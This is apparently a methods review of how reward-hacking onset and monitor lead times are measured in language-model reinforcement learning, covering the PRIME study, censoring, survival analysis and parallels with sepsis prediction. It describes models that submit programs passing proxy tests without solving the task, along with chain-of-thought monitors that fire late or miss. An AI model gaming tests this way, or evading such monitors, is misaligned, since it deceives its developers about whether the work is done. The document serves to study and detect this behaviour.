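Beigi and colleagues define onset as "sustained hacking", a prevalence marker that requires a hack rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations. Requiring two evaluations guards against a single noisy batch. Onset came at about step 164, which gives the combined score a lead time of about +40 steps. The alarm and onset steps both come from curves averaged over runs, so they don't show how often the alarm came first in individual runs.

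Onset comes earlier when measured by the gold pass rate, which peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12 while the proxy pass rate rose to 0.86.

The paper also follows one task, sorting a list, through four checkpoints. The model solved it honestly at step 20, but at steps 40, 80 and 140 it submitted a program that passed the proxy tests without sorting anything. Hacking had begun by step 40 if onset is defined as the first instance.

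| Signal | Alarm step | Lead to sustained hacking (step 164) | Lead to gold peak (about step 100) | Lead to exploit in the example (step 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | 27 | +137 | +73 | +13 |
| Proxy recognition | 47 | +117 | +53 | −7 |
| Exploit reasoning | 103 | +61 | −3 | −63 |
| Combined score | 124 | +40 | −24 | −84 |

Beigi and colleagues report leads only against sustained hacking. The last two columns are plain subtractions of the dates in their paper.

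The example is much weaker evidence than the other two markers because it is a single task. On another task, the model might not have cheated until after step 164. It also has no checkpoint between steps 20 and 40, so the exploit could have appeared up to 19 steps earlier, and every lead in that column could be that much lower. However, the model's reasoning treated the exploit as a correct solution at step 40, was unsure at step 80, and acknowledged that the program didn't solve the task only at step 140. If onset requires the model to recognise the cheat, this example dates it to step 140 and the combined score has a lead of +16.

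The lead of −3 for exploit reasoning against the gold peak is too close to zero for its sign to be reliable. The researchers also measured each component inside the model by projecting the model's activations onto a direction associated with high scores for that component. These readings crossed their thresholds at steps 22, 43 and 96, slightly before the answers did, which turns the −3 into +4. They could not have served as a live alarm in the same run because the researchers computed the directions from a checkpoint at step 200, well after hacking had become established. To use them as a live alarm, a developer would have to take the directions from an earlier run.

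The activations do seem to contribute to hacking. When the researchers removed all three directions, the hack rate dropped by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems without an evaluator barely changed (0.61 to 0.59). Narrow honest solutions also became rarer and ordinary failures more common, so the directions may help the model pass the tests whether or not it hacks.

Another possible onset is the start of misaligned answers outside coding. The researchers asked every checkpoint the questions that first revealed emergent misalignment, and the rate of misaligned answers began to rise about 45 steps after the PRIME score did. Counting from the combined score's alarm puts this rise at about step 169, shortly after sustained hacking began.

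### Why gold reward peaked before hacks were common

Robust honest solutions dominated early in training, then declined as narrow honest solutions became more common, and outright hacks took over last.

A narrow solution might handle the small inputs in the proxy tests but fail on large ones. It gets the same proxy reward as a full solution, so training doesn't favor the full one. Suppose 49 of 100 rollouts pass both the proxy and gold tests at step 100, and 15 of them are later replaced by programs that pass the proxy tests but only half of the gold tests. The share that passes both falls to 34%, so gold reward has already peaked, although the hack rate is still zero.

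Deng and colleagues saw a similar order in their environment with visible examples, where ordinary wrong programs came before copied answers. In both studies, programs that an honest but careless programmer might write can open the gap between proxy and gold reward.

The date of sustained hacking depends on whether narrow solutions count as hacks. If Beigi and colleagues had set the limit on gold reward at 0.8 instead of 0.1, these solutions would count, and the hack rate would reach 25% earlier, which would shorten the lead time of every signal.

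Other prevalence thresholds also move the onset. The hack rate was 25% at step 164 and about 40% at step 180, so the odds of hacking doubled in 16 steps. At that pace, the rate would reach 50% at about step 189, for a lead of +65 under Deng and colleagues' rule.

The step at which the hack rate passed Anthropic's 2% mark is much harder to estimate. Extending the same pace backwards puts it at about step 100, for a lead of −24 steps. But Beigi and colleagues describe the hack rate as rising over the last 60 steps of training. If the run ended at about step 200, the rate could have passed 2% as late as step 140, for a lead of +16.

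### Whether the score adds to the hack rate

Both $\Phi$ and the hack rate rise during training, so $\Phi$ might predict future hacking only because it tracks current hacking. To test this, Beigi and colleagues took 200 checkpoints from before sustained onset, sorted them by current hack rate and current $\Phi$, and looked up the hack rate 20 steps later.

| Current hack rate | Low $\Phi$ | Middle $\Phi$ | High $\Phi$ |
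|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 5% to 15% | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 15% to 30% | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

In every row, a higher $\Phi$ goes with more hacking later. Checkpoints that hacked in under 5% of rollouts but had a high $\Phi$ reached 37% on average, while those that already hacked in 15% to 30% but had a low $\Phi$ reached only 25%. Ranking these two groups by their current hack rate alone would have put them in the wrong order.

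Each row covers a wide range of hack rates, which may explain part of the pattern. The top row includes rates of both 0.5% and 4.5%, and the checkpoints with a high $\Phi$ are probably nearer the upper end. But even a checkpoint at 5% would reach only about 11% in 20 steps if its odds of hacking doubled every 16 steps. To reach 37%, the odds would have to double about every six steps. A high $\Phi$ therefore seems to mark checkpoints where hacking is about to grow unusually fast.

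It's less clear how far this would hold in new runs. With nine cells, the average cell has 22 checkpoints, and the cell for a low hack rate and a high $\Phi$ may have far fewer, since the two usually rise together. Checkpoints from the same run also resemble each other. A stronger test would predict the later hack rate in runs that weren't used to set the boundaries, and compare $\Phi$ with the exact current hack rate and the training step as predictors.

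The two measures also need different information. A developer has to run a gold evaluator on fresh rollouts throughout training to compute the hack rate, but computing $\Phi$ requires gold scores only once, for the fixed set of solutions, plus two judge models at each checkpoint.

### A spell of gold reward

At about step 180, with the hack rate at 40% and $\Phi$ at 0.74, the researchers copied the model and continued training under different rewards. When they switched to gold reward, the hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, while $\Phi$ stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps of gold reward, with the hack rate at 3%, they restored the flawed proxy. Hacking reached sustained onset again in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps from the start of the original run.

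Beigi and colleagues describe this as a 7.5-fold acceleration and conclude that gold reward suppresses the hacking without removing the ability behind it. However, the two climbs cover different ranges, because the first began at a much lower hack rate. If the odds of hacking had doubled every 16 steps throughout the first climb, going from 3% to 25% would have taken about 55 steps. The rebound made the same rise about two and a half times as fast. This still suggests that something not visible in the hack rate survived the period of gold reward, but the effect is much smaller.

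An alarm based on $\Phi$ would have sounded throughout those 80 steps, while the model was getting more honest. If the flawed proxy had never returned, the alarm would have been false. Since it did return, a second onset followed at about step 282, and the alarm that first sounded at step 124 could count as 158 steps early.

$\Phi$ also stayed high, at 0.73, in a copy that continued with a proxy whose three weaknesses the researchers had fixed. Under random rewards, it fell back to about 0.15 over 70 steps. The score therefore responds to whether the reward is consistent, but a high value doesn't show whether a loophole remains.

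In three other copies, the researchers closed two of the weaknesses and left one open. Within 60 steps, between 49% and 61% of rollouts hacked through the open weakness. Exploit reasoning about that weakness rose 12 to 17 steps before its use did. These leads are much shorter than the 61 steps in the original run, probably because the model had already learned to hack and only had to change its method.

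### The threshold behind the 40 steps

Beigi and colleagues' forecasts show how much the lead depends on their descriptive threshold of $\Phi$ = 0.35. Sustained hacking followed within about 20 steps of a $\Phi$ of 0.55, within about 40 steps of 0.35, and more than 60 steps after 0.15. These intervals give the following leads when converted into alarm dates.

| Alarm threshold for $\Phi$ | Approximate alarm step | Lead to sustained hacking | Lead to gold peak |
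|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | before 104 | over +60 | better than −4 |
| 0.35 | 124 | +40 | −24 |
| 0.55 | 144 | +20 | −44 |

Only the lowest of these thresholds, 0.15, could warn of the gold peak. But the researchers give roughly the same level for an honest model, so an alarm set there would go off in runs where nothing is wrong.

The PRIME study takes its 0.35 threshold from the same averaged curves that supply the 40-step lead. A fair test would fix the threshold in advance and apply it to other models. The paper's comparison of model sizes hints at what might happen. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model ended training with a $\Phi$ of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%, without triggering the alarm. That is the correct result under the 25% marker, which treats the run as censored, but under a 2% marker the model did learn to hack and the alarm missed it.

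Models with similar scores can also hack at different rates. Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct ended with a higher $\Phi$ than the main Qwen model (0.82 against 0.78) but a lower hack rate (48% against 65%). The researchers suggest that Llama's safety training suppressed hacks it was able to produce.

### Is the earliest component specific to hacking?

Correctness self-assessment is the only component that precedes all three onsets in the lead table. It is also the component most likely to rise in any coding run, with or without a loophole.

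The scoring rules reward a clear verdict on a solution even if the verdict is wrong, so an answer that confidently calls a hack correct can score 4 or 5. At step 40, after self-assessment had crossed its threshold, the model described 82% of the fixed hacks as correct in its reasoning and 11% as wrong. By step 200, it described 14% as correct and 74% as wrong. The early rise in self-assessment therefore can't mean that the model had learned to distinguish passing the tests from solving the task.

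Reinforcement learning often makes a model's verdicts more confident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds that training on rewards for verifiably correct answers makes models more confident and more overconfident. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) finds that ordinary reinforcement learning makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right.

Real skill at judging answers can improve as well. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) trained models on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use, then had them judge their own answers. Across models, the correlation between task performance and judging skill was 0.63 when they saw only the final answer and −0.53 when they saw the full reasoning. The PRIME questions show the model a finished program without the reasoning behind it, which is closer to the answer-only condition.

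In the PRIME study, scores for self-assessment correlated only weakly with scores for exploit reasoning (0.28), and the correlation fell to 0.12 after adjusting for the training step, the hack label and several other factors. The study also compared each component with a direction for ordinary coding success in the activations. The components were easier to detect than coding success, most clearly proxy recognition and exploit reasoning.

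A run trained on gold reward from step 0 would show whether self-assessment also passes 0.25 near step 27 in a model that never learned to hack. The researchers' gold-reward copies can't show this because they began at step 180, from a model that already hacked. If it does, an alarm based on self-assessment would sound in every run, and its 137-step lead would be useless as a warning. Exploit reasoning is a better candidate for a signal specific to hacking, but it crossed its threshold 76 steps after self-assessment did, when gold reward was already at its peak.

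## How the choice of marker changes lead times across many runs

The seven cases date the start of hacking with seven different rules, which differ in more than their thresholds.

| Case | Marker | Threshold | What counts | Out of | How often measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | First instance | One exploit | Solutions that pass the flawed checker and fail the secure one | Up to 64 completions per problem | Eight checkpoints, mostly further apart as training goes on |
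| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Prevalence | Above 2% | Successful hacks | Episodes in one training step | Every step |
| Prime Intellect | Prevalence | 50% | Texts with the planted word | 128 texts | Every step |
| Deng and colleagues | Prevalence | 50% | Successful hacks, failed attempts, and working code with rigged tests | Usually 256 rollouts | Every step |
| Gao and colleagues | Divergence | Peak of gold reward | Mean gold score | Sampled answers | Along the distance from the starting model |
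| CHERRL | Divergence and prevalence together | Gap of 0.08 to 0.12, and 15% to 30% use of the trick | Reward gap and planted trick | All outputs for the gap, top-scoring outputs for the trick | Every step, averaged over five |
| PRIME study | Prevalence | 25% at two evaluations in a row | Programs that pass the proxy tests and fail nearly all the gold tests | Current rollouts | Each evaluation |

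The first row applies the first-instance rule to EleutherAI's data. EleutherAI's own forecasts used an exploit rate of 10% as the threshold instead, so the run has at least two onset dates.

### One run: every lead moves by the same amount

Suppose markers A and B date onset in the same run to steps $t_A$ and $t_B$. The lead times of an alarm are $L_A = t_A - t_{\text{alarm}}$ and $L_B = t_B - t_{\text{alarm}}$. Subtracting one from the other removes the alarm:

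$$L_B - L_A = t_B - t_A$$

Changing the onset marker shifts every signal's lead in a run by the same number of steps. If a later marker adds 30 steps to one lead, it adds 30 to the others, and the signal that fired first still has the longest lead. A lead changes sign only if its alarm falls between the two onset dates. In the PRIME study, dating onset by the gold peak instead of sustained hacking takes 64 steps off each of the four leads, but only the leads of the two alarms between those dates turn negative.

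Finding out which of two signals fires first doesn't require an onset date. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested two versions of its chain-of-thought monitor, one of which also saw the proxy score. In the VerInstruct self-praise run, the version with scores raised its alarm at step 290 and the other at step 332, a difference of 42 steps whatever the onset date.

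Both versions flagged the same three runs. The version with scores fired earlier in two of them, by 42 and 20 steps, and 21 steps later in the third. Its total distance from the reference onset, which counts early and late dates equally, was worse (300 steps against 217).

The identity holds only if the alarm time stays fixed. If researchers tune the alarm threshold to forecast a 50% hack rate and then retune it for a 2% marker, they change both the start and the end of the lead time.

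### Many runs: an invented example

Changing the marker shifts lead times by different amounts in different runs, so it can change the medians and even the ranking of signals. The three runs below are invented. Each cell gives the onset step, with the lead time in brackets.

| Run | Alarm | First exploit found | 2% hack rate | Gold peak | 50% hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 60 (−5) | 70 (+5) | 80 (+15) | 90 (+25) |
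| B | 100 | 60 (−40) | 120 (+20) | 150 (+50) | 260 (+160) |
| C | 110 | 60 (−50) | 140 (+30) | never | never |
| Median lead | | −40 | +20 | +32.5 | +92.5 |

The first exploit appears at step 60 in all three runs, and in each run the alarm comes after it but before the 2% marker. Moving from the 2% marker to the 50% marker adds 20 steps to the lead time in run A and 140 in run B.

Under the 2% marker, run C's alarm gives the longest warning of the three. Under the gold-peak and 50% markers, no onset follows that alarm, so it counts as false. The signal is therefore correct in all three runs under the 2% marker but in only two under the others, although the model and the signal are unchanged.

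Run C also affects the change in the median lead because it is included at the 2% marker but not at the gold peak. The median rises by 12.5 steps between the two markers, from 20 to 32.5. In runs A and B alone, it rises by 20 steps, from 12.5 to 32.5.

A second signal raises alarms in the same runs at steps 62, 90 and 125. Under the first-instance marker its leads are −2, −30 and −65, and its median of −30 is better than the first signal's −40. Under the 2% marker its leads are +8, +30 and +15, and its median of +15 is worse than the first signal's +20. The ranking by median reverses even though the gap between the two alarms in each run is the same under both markers. The difference between the signals' mean leads is also the same under both, at less than one step. A safer way to compare two signals on the same runs is to subtract their alarm steps run by run and summarise the differences.

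### The same number of steps in different papers

Comparisons between papers are even less reliable, because hacking spreads much faster in some than in others. The next table is based on the doubling times estimated earlier from four sets of results and on the assumption that each hack rate follows a logistic curve.

| Case | Odds of hacking double every | Lead added by moving from a 25% to a 50% marker | Hack rate 20 steps before it reaches 50% |
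|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, "silver" | 3 steps | 5 steps | 1% |
| CHERRL, HealthBench lexical | 7 steps | 11 steps | 12% |
| PRIME study | 16 steps | 25 steps | 30% |
| CHERRL, VerInstruct format | 180 steps | 285 steps | 48% |

In the CHERRL rows, the rate is the share of top-scoring outputs that use the trick. In Prime Intellect's runs, a lead of +20 steps against a 50% marker means that the alarm came while the hack was still rare, but in the format run it means that almost half of the top-scoring outputs already used the trick. Readers can tell these situations apart if a paper reports the hack rate at the alarm as well as the lead in steps.

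The amount of training per step also varies. Prime Intellect used 128 texts, while Deng and colleagues varied the number from 128 to 1,024 rollouts per step.

### Runs that never reach the marker

Run C is censored under the last two markers, so researchers have to decide how to treat it. If it ended at step 200, three treatments of the 50% marker give different answers.

| Treatment of run C | Median onset | Median lead |
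|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 175 | +92.5 |
| Record its last step as its onset | 200 | +90 |
| Survival estimate | 260 | +160 |

Leaving out a run in which the alarm fired but hacking never reached the onset marker makes the typical onset look too early, because the remaining runs are those in which hacking spread fast enough to be seen. It also hides the false alarm. The lead time may look longer or shorter, depending on when the alarm fired in the missing runs.

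Recording the last step treats the end of the run as an onset. Run C's alarm then gets a lead of +90 steps even though the model never hacked, and that lead grows with the length of the run. If the model had trained until step 400 without hacking, the lead would be +290.

When a run is censored, meaning it never crosses the threshold, Deng and colleagues record its last step as the onset date. This is reasonable for their purpose because they predict percentiles of the onset date. If all runs of a recipe have the same length, a percentile is correct as long as enough runs cross the threshold. With two censored runs out of ten, the median and the 20th percentile are both real onset dates. If the median run is censored, the recorded median is only a lower bound. If that happened with any of the problem orderings they chose to delay hacking, the true delay would be larger than the 96.6% they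 report.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, counts a censored run for as long as it lasted. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of runs that have not reached the marker by step $t$ is

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{e_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $e_i$ is the number of runs that reach the marker at step $t_i$ and $n_i$ is the number that could still have done so just before. At step 90, run A is one of three, so $S$ falls to 2/3. Run C drops out of the count at step 200. At step 260, run B is the only run left, so $S$ falls to zero. The median onset is the first step at which $S$ is 1/2 or less, which is step 260.

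The same method works for lead times if steps are counted from the alarm. Run A reaches the marker after 25 steps and run B after 160, while run C ends after 90 steps without reaching it. The estimated median lead time is 160 steps. With only three runs, these estimates are very rough. A run whose alarm came after onset can't be included, because the count would start after the event.

Survival methods have two weaknesses. They assume that runs end for reasons unrelated to hacking. An engineer who stops a run because the alarm fired, or because gold reward was falling, breaks that assumption, and if every alarm stops a run, nobody can observe a lead time. The methods also don't separate runs that would hack later from runs that never would. On Wong and colleagues' easier problems, 40% of runs didn't hack, and doubling their length hardly changed this. The survival curve then levels off, and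 the share of runs that hacked within a stated number of steps is more useful than a median.

Prime Intellect reports "Tuesday" as taking more than 100 steps, which keeps information that would be lost if the run were dropped. Keeping such runs also matters in its experiment with a system message that allowed the model to optimise for any scoring pattern. With this message, hacking took off at step 51 in the 1-billion-parameter model, 13 steps earlier than without it. In the 3-billion-parameter model, hacking took off at step 66 without the message but didn't take off within 100 steps with it, a delay of at least 34 steps. Leaving that run out would have removed the evidence that the message affected the two models differently.

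Onset can also fall before the first measurement, as with "whisper", or between two measurements, as with EleutherAI's 10% mark. An alarm raised between those two measurements could have come before or after onset.

Detectors can also fail to raise an alarm. In the CHERRL comparison, the researchers ran some detectors several times, averaged the onset steps from the trials that raised an alarm, and recorded the other trials separately as misses. A detector that fires in one trial out of three therefore gets its onset step from that trial alone. The researchers also left out the two runs without hacking, which they could have used to measure how often each detector raises a false alarm.

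### Choices that move a marker unnoticed

**Evaluation interval.** If researchers check the hack rate every 20 steps, they record onset an average of 9.5 steps late. If they read the alarm at every step, its measured lead is too long by the same amount. The lead is 9.5 steps too short on average when they compute the alarm every 20 steps but measure the hack rate at every step. This can happen with the PRIME score, which requires asking the model extra questions, while ordinary training rollouts already provide the hack rate. Widely spaced checkpoints can cause larger errors. EleutherAI measured exploit rates at checkpoints 100 and 228 with none in between, so an exploit type that passed 10% at step 101 would get an onset of 228.

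The CHERRL onset rule uses a five-step average of the reward gap that includes the two steps after the current one. If the gap jumps from 0 to 0.4 at step 100, the average at step 98 is already 0.08, which meets the lowest gap threshold two steps before the jump. An average over the current step and the four before it would reach 0.08 at step 100. For any curve, the centred average gives a date two steps earlier than the backward-looking one, but an alarm in a live run can use only the backward-looking average.

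A difference of two steps hardly matters in the format run, where the interval is 142 steps wide, but it is half the width of the interval in the HealthBench lexical run. The rule also skips steps with too few top-scoring outputs, so if step 100 is the only step in the window with enough of them, the smoothed share at step 98 comes entirely from step 100.

Requiring two consecutive high readings makes a false onset less likely. If a model hacks at a steady 20% and is evaluated ten times with 100 rollouts each, the chance of recording a false onset is 76% when the rule requires one reading of at least 25%, and 13% when it requires two in a row.

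A marker that requires two readings could be dated to either one. The first is closer to the change in the model, but at that point nobody knows whether a second will follow. If the PRIME study evaluated its model every 20 steps, the choice would change its 40-step lead by half.

The hack rate depends on which rollouts are counted in the denominator. Suppose 256 rollouts include 40 hacks, 60 honest solutions and 156 failures. The hack rate is 16% of all rollouts but 40% of those that earned full reward, so a 25% threshold is crossed only when the rate is measured over rewarded rollouts. The rate over all rollouts is better suited to studying how the model usually behaves, while the rate over rewarded rollouts is better suited to studying what training is currently reinforcing.

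Whether the onset marker counts failed attempts should depend on what the signal responds to. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can flag a plan to rig the tests even if the plan fails. If only successful hacks count, this flag is an early warning. Under Deng and colleagues' broader label, which includes failed attempts, the same flag detects hacking that has already begun, so part of the lead time disappears.

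Averaging curves across runs before measuring the lead can hide runs in which the warning came too late. In a hypothetical set of three runs, the hack rate jumps from 0 to 60% at steps 100, 160 and 220, and a warning score jumps from 0 to 0.8 at steps 120, 130 and 140. The average hack rate passes 25% at step 160 and the average score passes 0.35 at step 130, so the lead is 30 steps. The leads in the individual runs are −20, +30 and +80 steps, where the negative lead means the warning came after the hacking began. The PRIME study's 40-step lead could hide late warnings in the same way.

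### The same problem in sepsis prediction

Hospitals use models to predict sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. No test shows when sepsis begins, so researchers date its onset with rules based on medical records. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, scored one unchanged model against three official definitions. The model produced a risk score every 15 minutes during 198,494 hospital visits, and clinicians didn't see the scores.

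| Definition and main use | Cases | Median time from arrival to onset | Median lead time | AUROC | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, clinical research | 5,832 | 4.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1, hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 5.8 hours | 4.5 hours | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event, public health surveillance | 3,881 | 1.7 hours | 1.4 hours | 0.85 | 5.9% |

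Lead times closely follow onset times. Median onset is 1.7 hours later under SEP-1 than under Sepsis-3, and the median lead is 1.1 hours longer. Under the Adult Sepsis Event definition, onset is 2.4 hours earlier and the lead is 2.0 hours shorter. The changes in onset and lead time don't match exactly because each definition includes different patients.

The alarm threshold also seems to have changed. The threshold that Dutta and colleagues give for Sepsis-3 flagged 21.2% of visits, or about 42,000. Since there were only 2,366 SEP-1 cases, at most 5.6% of those flags could have been correct under SEP-1, but the reported figure is 6.8%. The SEP-1 figures must therefore come from a higher threshold. A higher threshold cannot make an alarm earlier, yet SEP-1 has the longest lead.

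In a second study, *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) applied three readings of the Sepsis-3 definition to intensive-care records. The readings dated onset to the decline in organ function, to the first sign that doctors suspected an infection, or to whichever came first. The researchers trained three types of model separately for each reading.

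A set of decision trees was the best model under every rule. But its AUROC under the earliest-event rule (0.829) was lower than the worst model's under the suspicion rule (0.844), so a reader comparing two papers that used different rules could pick the worse model.

Much of the difference between rules arose because each rule excluded different patients. Cohen and colleagues left out anyone who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care, and who that was depended on the rule. When they applied the strictest exclusion to all three rules, the spread in AUROC for their neural network shrank from 6.3 percentage points to 1.2. The equivalent for training runs is to compare two markers only on runs that reached both, as with runs A and B above, and to report the remaining runs separately.

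### What a reported lead time should state

Cancer screening has a well-known trap called lead-time bias: if a scan finds a tumour at age 60 that symptoms would have revealed at 63, and the patient dies at 65 either way, survival after diagnosis rises from two years to five although nobody lived longer. A later onset marker lengthens a warning in a similar way, without making the alarm any earlier. A reader can discount this effect only if a paper gives enough detail to recalculate the lead:

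- **The onset rule.** This includes the threshold, the label, the denominator, the number of outputs per measurement, the interval between measurements and any smoothing. If the rule needs several readings in a row, the paper should say which one is the date.
- **The alarm rule.** Readers need the same details for the alarm, and whether the researchers fixed its threshold before they saw the runs they report.
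- **Both dates for every run.** With these, anyone can apply the identity above and check how often the alarm was late.
- **A second marker.** Researchers who have already measured the hack rate throughout a run can date onset at both 2% and 50% at no extra cost. If the lead has the same sign under both, the claim of early warning does not depend on the choice between them.
- **Every run without a pair of dates.** Some runs have an alarm and no onset, some an onset and no alarm, and some neither. Their lengths matter, and so does the reason why each one ended.
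- **The time needed to act.** Twenty steps may take minutes or days, and a person may have to read the flagged outputs before anything happens.

Counting alarms over windows of the same length in runs that hack and runs that don't makes for a fairer test, because false alarms then have an equal chance to occur in both. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* uses windows of different lengths. It takes the highest risk score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. A long stay gives a patient without sepsis many more chances to set off the alarm. If a signal crosses its threshold by chance at 1% of evaluations, it has an 8% chance of doing so in eight evaluations and a 63% chance in 100.

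It also helps to know whether people had already noticed the problem. Dutta and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the predictions made before doctors ordered a lactic acid blood test, which they often order when they suspect sepsis. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Removing the predictions made after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics caused no such drop. An alarm during training could likewise come well before a 50% marker but after an engineer had seen the first rigged test.

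A complete report on the three invented runs takes only a few sentences. The first exploit appeared at step 60 in each run, and the alarm, with a threshold fixed in advance, fired at steps 65, 100 and 110. The rate of successful hacks, measured on 256 rollouts at every step, took 5, 20 and 30 steps after the alarm to pass 2%. It took 25 steps after the alarm to pass 50% in the first run and 160 in the second. The third run ended at step 200, as planned, without reaching 50%.
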